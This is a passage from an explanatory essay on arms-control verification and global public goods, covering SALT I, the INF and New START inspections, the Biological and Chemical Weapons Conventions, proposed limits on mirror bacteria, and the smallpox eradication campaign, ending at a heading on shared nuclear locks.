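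Inspectors could have watched these too, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them because it feared they would find out how few weapons it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A state may guard its weaknesses even more carefully than its strengths, and the United States likewise did not want Japan to learn how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

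### SALT I and the satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also privately disliked the inspections, because Soviet visitors might learn about the design of American warheads. In an online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman compare this failure with SALT I, the 1972 agreement that limited both sides' long-range missile launchers.

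SALT I required no inspectors. Negotiators limited silos and submarines, which satellites could photograph, instead of directly limiting missiles, which satellites could not reliably count. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement mainly to better satellites, and the choice of what to limit supports their explanation. However, American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, four years before the 1964 freeze proposal, so the improvement was in quality and coverage. Coe and Vaynman also mention another likely cause in their appendix. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind, but by 1972 it had largely caught up.

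Both governments also had a strong motive to save money. Perkovich's *No Losers* reproduces part of a secret letter from January 1967 in which President Johnson warned the Soviet premier that building missile defences, and then more missiles to overcome them, would cost both sides enormous sums and make neither much safer. The savings from avoiding this race correspond to the surplus, S, in the model.

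The agreement limited only what satellites could see, so it did not restrict how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries added more. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed with larger ones. Verification had helped make an agreement possible, but it had also shifted the competition towards things that were harder to count.

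### How the INF negotiators made inspection tolerable

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could not reliably check such a ban because the missiles were small and travelled on vehicles that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as a plan to discover the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons.

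American officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and could visit factories that made stealth aircraft and advanced radar. Critics inside the government called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet officials inspect even a breakfast-cereal plant. The CIA wanted to abandon on-site inspection.

The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a way around the problem. The same Soviet factory made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory's exit that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. An inspector would learn whether the missile was an SS-20 and very little else. The Soviets still watched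 the device closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules permitted.

Soviet leaders had meanwhile changed their minds about the danger of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. They had come to suspect that the army was hiding its incompetence from them as well as keeping secrets from the Americans. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the American proposal allowed them only as far as the gates.

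In the model's terms, the scanner gave inspectors the information they needed with less risk to security, and the Politburo came to believe that more openness was safe. The evidence for both changes is good. It is less clear how much the Soviet reassessment led to Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to seek a treaty, since he may already have wanted one and looked for reasons to stop worrying.

### What INF and New START inspectors counted

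INF inspectors first checked the missiles and launchers at each side's bases against the numbers it had declared. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles and returned to confirm that closed sites stayed closed. Each side could also make a limited number of visits at short notice and kept a permanent team at the gate of one factory in the other country. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

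The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later deployed a new missile that the treaty forbade. American intelligence detected the violation without inspectors, but years of complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, addressed the gap that SALT I had left. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so inspectors had to find out how many warheads a missile actually carried. Each country allowed up to 18 inspections a year, more than twice the number Kennedy had asked for in 1963. Up to ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose.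 Covers hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them. (Each bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry.)

Inspectors can detect large-scale cheating even if they check only one missile at a time. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in five, ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of the violations. If the extra warheads were on only one missile in 50, the chance would fall to 18 percent, but cheating on that scale would also matter much less.

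The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In August, Dodge (2026) wrote in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that President Trump was interested in new negotiations but that it was still unclear what would follow New START.

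Each side can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space. Neither can confirm how many warheads a missile carries, and many missiles could carry more than they do now. The treaty also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification, but that ban has lapsed.

A successor treaty would be harder to negotiate because China is rapidly enlarging its nuclear force. Perkovich explains that the United States believes it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and therefore needs more capability than either has. Neither country has much reason to agree to that. The rough equality that helped make SALT I possible has no simple equivalent among three rivals.

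### Political change as an opportunity

The model explains why inspection is costly, but it explains the final stage of the 1963 talks less well. Khrushchev had already accepted three inspections, and two more would have revealed little extra about the Soviet Union. It seems unlikely that security concerns made three acceptable but five too many, and domestic opposition is a better explanation.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because of the trade-off. Without it, governments could accept whatever level of monitoring satisfied the most suspicious politicians. This argument holds for opponents who really want certainty, but not for those who want the weapons. The Joint Chiefs, for example, wanted to resume testing in 1961 because the pause was delaying weapons development, and perfect inspection would not have changed that. Some offers of inspection were also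 insincere. In 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British proposal partly because he expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame.

Vaynman (2026) takes a more hopeful view of domestic politics in *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713. She argues that agreements become more likely when political change in one country makes its rivals less sure what it will do. The change might be a new leader, a different cabinet or public unrest. It need not bring a reformer to power, because the uncertainty itself creates the opportunity.

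In an example with invented payoffs, a state gains 3 compared with having no agreement if its rival keeps a deal, and loses 5 if the rival cheats. Inspections cut the loss from cheating to 1, but they also reduce the state's payoff by 0.5, through exposed secrets and expense, whether or not the rival cheats.

| Belief that the rival will cheat | Expected value without inspections | Expected value with inspections |
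|---|---|---|
| 90% | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.1 |

A state that is almost sure its rival will cheat should refuse any deal. If a change of leadership makes it unsure, a deal with thorough inspections becomes worth trying. Vaynman calls this "risking". States that already trust each other can do without inspections, and often without a written agreement. If political change makes them less confident, they may "hedge" by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

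Vaynman uses the INF talks as her example of risking. At a meeting with President Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. A few months earlier, Soviet advisers had written memos about Reagan's difficulties, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the treaty. This is compatible with the earlier model, since new leaders may be more willing to reconsider what inspections would reveal. But political upheaval is much more common than arms control, so uncertainty can at most make an agreement possible.

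### Does arms control fail when states need it?

Sceptics such as the strategist Colin Gray have argued that arms control is possible only between states friendly enough not to need it, because the hostility that makes states want it also means it must fail. Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours a stronger American nuclear force, applies Gray's argument to the past century. She concludes that democracies usually obey treaties, while authoritarian rivals use them to restrain the democracies and break them when convenient.

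Her evidence includes Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles from the day it signed, Japanese and German warships that exceeded the naval limits, and the growth of the Soviet arsenal after SALT I. She also argues that treaties weakened the United States. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s and, in her view, lost much of its ability to design and make new warheads. The Coe–Vaynman model leaves out this kind of lost capacity to respond.

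The record does not support the strongest version of Gray's claim. The superpowers agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty nine months after nearly going to war over Cuba, and on SALT I while supporting opposite sides in Vietnam. A weaker version fits better, because the deepest cuts came as relations improved under Gorbachev and after the Cold War. Perkovich accepts that political relations affect arms control but thinks restraint can also improve relations. He also points out that democracies can be unreliable treaty partners too. Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, as it did from the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the nuclear deal with Iran when the other parties were complying.

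Dodge is most persuasive about what happens after a violation. Governments that have staked their reputation on a treaty are slow to announce that it has failed, and Germany and Japan faced few consequences for their early violations. One exception is the radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the missile-defence treaty, a violation it eventually corrected. Dodge wants Congress to require a list of likely violations, with specific consequences for each, before it approves an agreement. Supporters of arms control have just as much reason to want this, because the left-hand side of the Coe–Vaynman inequality assumes that B loses its reward when A catches it cheating. If A does nothing, B keeps the reward, and even perfect detection will not deter it.

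## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972, the year of SALT I. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons, but it included no way to check that members complied. It took effect in 1975 and now has 189 member countries, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

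### What the treaty bans and why nobody checks

The 1925 agreement that van Kleffens criticised in 1946 banned only the use of biological weapons. The 1972 convention also forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile or acquire them, and requires members to destroy any they have. It covers any germ or toxin "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, rather than a list of forbidden germs. This wording extends to inventions nobody had thought of in 1972, but it makes compliance depend on purpose, so the same germ may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant.

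A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia holds the veto it inherited from the Soviet Union.

British diplomats proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, when talks on banning them together with chemical weapons had stalled. They doubted that any inspection system could reliably detect secret production, because a biological weapons plant can be small and look like an ordinary laboratory. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors in any case.

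The United States could accept a ban it could not verify because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable and thought nuclear weapons would deter anyone from using them against America. They also saw an advantage in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy. Being the only unarmed state was the worst outcome for states A and B, but Nixon's advisers did not think this was true of biological weapons, so the United States had little to lose by giving them up alone.

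### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

Soviet leaders, by contrast, greatly expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Some of its institutes did make them, which made the cover more convincing. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

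Mistrust may have helped sustain the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme until he toured the former American weapons sites in December 1991. If his account is right, inspections of the United States might have weakened one Soviet argument for cheating.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The argument went on for more than a decade because no outsider had a right to investigate.

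The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city in 1992. The security police had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples, and families remembered where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Farm animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson had earlier thought the meat story plausible. Investigators with access in 1979 could probably have disproved it quickly.

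Defectors had meanwhile revealed the programme behind the leak. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what Western intelligence had missed. American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was for weapons, though their hosts insisted it was defensive. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the programme's exposure to defectors and concludes that the convention relied too heavily on countries' reports about themselves.

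In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths and that the programme had broken the treaty. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that September to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, after disputes over access to military laboratories and private companies, and Russia never opened its main military sites. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

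### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe, the political scientists who proposed the AI "cartel", compare biology with other technologies that states have tried to control. They argue that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label explains little. They focus instead on two properties that vary between technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. It is high when a weapon looks different from its civilian counterpart, comes from a different production line or appears in different places, and low when a country can quickly convert one into the other.

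Monitoring a technology exposes more when the technology is highly integrated, meaning that it has spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products that use the same parts. In the Coe–Vaynman model, low distinguishability increases how much inspectors must see to verify compliance, and high integration reduces how much a state can reveal without endangering its security.

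Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, so the study has 29 cases:

| | Low integration (inspection exposes little) | High integration (inspection exposes much) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | **Long-range missiles since 1970.** Agreement is easiest. 2 cases. | **Warships.** States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. 16 cases. |
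| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | **Fissile material**, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 cases. | **Biotechnology since 1953.** The "dead zone", where agreement is hardest. 5 cases. |

States reached agreements in the two easiest cases, long-range missiles and early space technology. The missile case adds to the explanation of SALT I. In 1962, American intelligence reported that Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971, the military missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe argue that these changes made missiles easier to identify, whether or not satellites had improved.

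Warships were easy to identify because they had heavy guns, armour and unusually powerful engines. In eight of the 16 cases in that group, states agreed to limits without inspections. When they needed inspectors, they restricted where those inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at agreed ports of entry.

Fissile material is harder to judge from outside, as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had pointed out. States still accepted International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections could convince Soviet leaders that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving them less reason to attack. In this group, states agreed on limits for nuclear, chemical and early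 biological technology, but not for early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles.

The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and modern biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement covering any of the five. Efforts to control space technology failed even though it had once been easy to control. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, confident that they could recognise one. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans replied that it was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

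The framework explains this failure well, but five cases are a small basis for a general rule. Vaynman and Volpe also treat the biological convention as evidence for their theory, on the ground that it has serious verification problems. This makes the theory difficult to test, since an agreement in the dead zone counts in its favour as long as the agreement is weak. (They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.)

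The article describes both chemical and biological weapons as handled by a few specialised military units, while related civilian technologies are used throughout the economy. Yet it classes chemical technology as having low integration and modern biotechnology as having high integration. The border of the dead zone is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and negotiators on chemical weapons managed to stay outside it.

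### How inspectors enter chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological treaty lacks. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member countries. The inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and make routine visits to industrial plants, including private ones. A member that suspects another can ask for a "challenge inspection", which may begin within 12 hours of notice. According to Wasil and colleagues, the suspected country cannot refuse it.

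Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets and pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Negotiators responded with "managed access", rules that let the host hide anything sensitive while inspectors look for violations. Before a challenge inspection, the host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample tests to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that inspectors need not learn the recipe for a legal product.

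On a large site, the host may let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones. If one of 20 buildings contains a forbidden production line, inspectors who choose five have a one-in-four chance of entering it. That chance is useful because the host does not know in advance which buildings to clear. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to prove its innocence in another way.

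Managed access lets inspectors answer a narrow question while revealing little else, as the X-ray scanner did at the Soviet missile factory. It works only if inspectors have such a question, and a guilty host can abuse its rules.

Armies need tonnes of a chemical weapon, and some of the listed chemicals have few peaceful uses, so finding them in the wrong place is often strong evidence of a violation. Finding a dangerous germ is more ambiguous, because it may occur naturally or belong to legitimate medical research. Living things also multiply, so an inspector can learn little from a small permitted stock about how much a country could make later. Managed access can protect a biotechnology company's secrets as well as a chemical company's, but biological inspections would produce weaker evidence.

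The OPCW's record is good but not perfect. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical stockpiles in July 2023, under international supervision. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Inspectors helped establish what had happened, and the other members suspended some of Syria's rights, but only after the attacks.

### The failed protocol of 2001 and the talks since

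In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance. It would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations of suspected cheating. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, but in July the United States rejected it and said that further changes could not save it.

American officials argued that the protocol would probably not catch a cheat and that it would expose trade secrets and American research on biological defence. A verification system can have both faults at once if the technology is in the dead zone. Politics also mattered, because the Bush administration was sceptical of arms control in general. In December 2001 it announced that it would leave the treaty on missile defences, which did not have this verification problem.

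Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when members created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group, which decides by consensus, failed to finish its work in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a report from a project that monitors the talks. That month the United States also held an event on a presidential proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the convention, but CBW Events (2025) noted that many details were unsettled.

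By the end of the working group's August 2026 session, delegates had accepted 93.5 percent of the draft report at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to agreement, because the chair had set aside some of the hardest subjects and nothing was final until members accepted the whole report. The United States raised questions about making verification legally binding. Importing countries wanted to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological technology, while exporting countries wanted to keep control over what they sold. Iran and Russia had objected repeatedly in recent sessions.

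Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported.

Even if the talks succeeded completely, they would not produce inspectors soon. The draft would set up one body to follow advances in science and another to help countries cooperate. It proposes a further working group on verification, but delegates were still arguing in August over what that group could discuss. A conference in 2027 would then have to adopt the recommendations.

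### Is an unverified ban worse than none?

A ban without inspectors can favour countries that cheat, since they gain a respectable reputation as well as an advantage over the honest countries that disarm. The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments may also take a treaty as evidence that a danger has passed and neglect their defences.

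The United States lost less than this suggests, however, because Nixon had given up the weapons before there was a treaty, and it is hard to identify one that the country would otherwise have kept. The Soviet programme was also older than the convention, and Soviet leaders might well have expanded it anyway, though the treaty gave them some cover.

CBW Events makes a stronger case for the convention, giving it a major part of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not spread as many people had feared. Nobody can measure the treaty's contribution, because armed forces may have avoided the weapons for the reasons Nixon's advisers gave. Iraq and South Africa both had secret programmes in the 1980s, although Iraq had signed the treaty and South Africa was a full member.

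The ban did not prevent the deaths in Sverdlovsk, but even a ban that governments break can have modest benefits. It can make cheating harder, because a government that must hide its weapons cannot train openly with them or use them in public threats, and any scientist it hires may later talk. The ban also meant that when Yeltsin admitted to the secret program, he was admitting that Russia had violated a treaty.

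The convention seems better than no treaty, mainly because its honest members did not think they needed biological weapons. An unverified ban would be much more dangerous if it covered a weapon that an honest country needed for its defence, or one that could give a cheat a decisive lead. New techniques could make biological weapons more reliable or easier to aim, in which case the American judgement of 1969 would become less secure and the lack of inspectors would matter more.

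### Mirror bacteria: restraint before a weapon exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed a ban on creating "mirror" bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses one form for its DNA and the opposite one for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural enemies could check its spread. In the worst case, it could cause fatal infections in many species, including humans, across much of the world.

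The scientists were unsure how likely this was, and most had begun as sceptics. They thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. Some had hoped to create it themselves, which makes their warning more persuasive. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without convincing evidence that it is safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine, should continue.

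The existing convention would forbid a mirror bacterium intended as a weapon, but it allows work for peaceful purposes, and the worst accident could come from a scientist with no hostile intent. Adamala and colleagues want to prohibit the organism whatever its purpose. That avoids the question of intent, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 did by making any national enrichment plant a violation. The ban would also sacrifice fewer benefits than the 1946 plan, because scientists can make useful mirror molecules without creating a living mirror cell.

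Support for the idea grew quickly. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised putting international safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible. By July, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association had jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror life. The British government had also promised to work on the risk, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on biological dangers. None of this is a binding international ban.

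Some advisers want to keep any rules narrow. At a discussion organised by a Geneva science foundation, Gérard Escher argued for a few clear limits instead of a sweeping framework, partly because public alarm can run ahead of the science (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). The scientists' proposal largely addresses this concern. Others worry that voluntary restraint will not last. A commentary in Think Global Health warns that once the technology exists, it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a determined person from using it.

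Governments have less reason to race for mirror life than for most weapons, because an organism that spreads everywhere would also threaten the country that made it. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) therefore advise the United States to renounce it even if it suspects that others are trying to create it. They recommend working openly with China, because secrecy could start a race.

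This reasoning depends on governments believing the warning. The RAND strategy identifies three kinds of people who might create mirror life anyway: those who reject the evidence of danger, those who think they can contain the organism, and those who expect to control it as a weapon. It also finds few reliable early signs that someone is trying. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) compares the present opportunity with January 1946, when governments began discussing control of atomic energy after the bomb had been built. Governments have started discussing mirror life before it exists, but a first success could be irreversible, so inspectors who arrived afterwards would be of little use.

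## Smallpox eradication and nuclear safety devices: protection shared by rivals

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972, they were also working together to eradicate smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela 2010) calls the eradication effort arguably their most successful collaboration of the Cold War. The absence of smallpox is a global public good, a benefit that reaches all countries whether or not they paid for it. Protection against nuclear accidents is another, but the United States has been much less willing to share the devices that provide it.

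### How the superpowers came to fight the same virus

In May 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still arrived from neighbours such as Iran and Afghanistan. Soviet officials therefore argued that governments could spend less on protecting their own people only if smallpox was eradicated everywhere, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020). The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates.

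The American government was unenthusiastic at first. It was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria that did not involve the Soviet Union, and Zhdanov's proposal looked like a bid for influence. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show that the United States could cooperate, so he promised to help end smallpox by 1975. Officials told foreign audiences that such programmes rose above the Cold War, while some defended them at home as a way to stop communism spreading among the poor. Manela thinks it helped that the WHO could take the credit, since neither superpower would have let the other have it.

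The United States supplied much of the money and the Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine, nearly 1.7 billion of roughly two billion doses. When problems arose with the quality of Soviet vaccine, Donald Henderson, the American who ran the programme, settled them quietly with Soviet officials. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the work of analysing samples.

The WHO began an intensive campaign in 1967. It had planned to vaccinate almost everyone in the affected countries, but soon concentrated on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. In India, 130,000 health workers periodically spent ten days searching every village, and eventually every house. The number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973 (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). Health workers found the last natural case in Merca,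 Somalia, on 26 October 1977. Bhattacharya and Campani warn against giving Americans too much of the credit, because national campaigns in Asia and Latin America had made significant progress before 1967.

Countries needed to trust that all the others were free of smallpox before they could safely stop vaccinating, but some governments had hidden cases. The WHO therefore sent 22 commissions of independent scientists to 63 countries, at least two years after each country's last known case. In 1974 Indonesia told the visiting commission that its members could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone. Few governments would have offered weapons inspectors the same access, but scientists looking for smallpox cases learned little of military value, so the trade-off between transparency and security hardly arose.

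Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was turning the same virus into a weapon. Ken Alibek, the former deputy chief of Biopreparat, wrote that the armed forces kept a stockpile of about 20 tonnes. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because people born after vaccination stopped would have no immunity. A government can evidently help remove a shared danger while secretly trying to exploit it.

### A bargain that nearly went unfunded

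Smallpox was expensive even for countries that no longer had it. Vaccination and other precautions cost the United States about $150 million in 1968, and nine Americans died from the vaccine that year. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), the WHO's official history, puts the worldwide cost of the disease in 1967 at more than $1.35 billion. Most of that is a rough estimate, extrapolated from India, of the lost earnings of people who died.

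The programme cost about $298 million from 1967 to 1979. Affected countries paid around $200 million, and $98 million came from abroad. Henderson argued that most affected countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what malaria campaigners can learn from smallpox. The United States, the largest donor, now saves its total contribution every 26 days.

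Yet the programme struggled constantly to raise money. In 1966 the WHO's members approved a budget of $2.4 million a year for the programme with only two votes to spare. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, stopped contributing after 1972 because the malaria campaign had disappointed it. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that he could not pay for the work there beyond April or May. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history, attributes each voluntary contribution to personal and often repeated appeals by the programme's staff.

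This is a puzzle for economists. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) estimates that the benefits to the world exceeded the costs by more than 400 to one, and argues that in theory neither eradication nor the aid it required should have suffered from free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. The United States gained $150 million a year from eradication, so it could have paid for the whole programme and recovered the money in about two years.

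The campaign must have been hard to fund partly because nobody knew it would work. Four earlier attempts to eradicate diseases had failed, and even Henderson was not confident until 1975. Governments also planned their budgets three to five years at a time, and people thank a government more readily for treating an illness than for preventing one. So the theory explains why cooperation on smallpox was possible, but not why it was so hard to pay for.

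### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The theory comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount may instead depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest:

- **Sum.** Every contribution adds to the total. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example. Each country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own effort, so it is tempted to leave the effort to others. A remedy is to agree on what everyone will contribute and check that they do.
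- **Weakest link.** The least effort made by anyone sets the level for all, as the lowest section of a sea wall decides whether an island floods. Smallpox could return from any country that still had it. Those who can afford to pay should help those who cannot.
- **Best shot.** The greatest single effort sets the level. If one laboratory discovers a vaccine and publishes the recipe, a second laboratory that discovers the same vaccine adds nothing. One rich country or a small group can pay for the work, but each may wait for another to do it.

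Free-riding should be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this in experiments where people chose their contributions in turn.

Weakest-link goods discourage free-riding. Suppose ten countries can each spend 3 on eliminating a disease, and each gains 10 if all of them succeed. If the other nine do their part, the tenth has a net gain of 7 by doing the same and gains nothing by shirking. But if a country expects another to fail, it does better to spend nothing, because its 3 would be wasted. The main obstacle is therefore doubt about whether every other country can and will succeed, and there was plenty of such doubt after the malaria campaign failed.

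Weakest-link goods also create a temptation to use force, because a few people who refuse can spoil the result for everyone. Most people accepted smallpox vaccination or were persuaded to, but in some places officials vaccinated people by force. In India, one team broke into a tribal leader's home at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle.

### Ten developers and one disaster

Many technological risks combine features of these types. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.6 percent a year. If one developer cuts its risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls only to about 8.7 percent, but if all ten do so, it falls to about 1 percent.

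Suppose a disaster would cost each developer 100 units and the precautions cost a developer 3 units a year. The table shows each developer's yearly payoff compared with nobody taking precautions.

| Who takes precautions | Total risk | Payoff to a careful developer | Payoff to a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | – | 0 |
| One developer | 8.7% | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| Nine developers | 1.9% | 4.7 | 7.7 |
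| All ten | 1.0% | 5.6 | – |

This is the problem of a sum good, with the same structure as the arms race between states A and B, because each developer does better by being careless, whatever the others do.

If nine developers are already careful, they can gain by paying the full cost of the tenth's precautions. Those precautions would cost 3 units and lower the total risk by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about 8 units to the nine combined. The smallpox donors were in a similar position with countries that could not afford to eliminate the disease alone.

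The careless developer matters even more if its risk is unusually high. With one developer at 10 percent and nine at 0.1 percent, the total risk is 10.8 percent, and almost all of it comes from the first developer. This is close to a weakest-link problem, so further money the nine spend on their own safety will reduce the total risk far less than money spent helping the careless one.

The precautions may also depend on a method that nobody has discovered yet. If the research would cost 20 units, no single developer would pay for it to gain 5.6 a year for what might be only a year or two. Ten developers sharing the cost would pay 2 each. The discovery is a best-shot good, but the reduction in risk depends on how many developers use the method.

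### When the United States shared its nuclear locks

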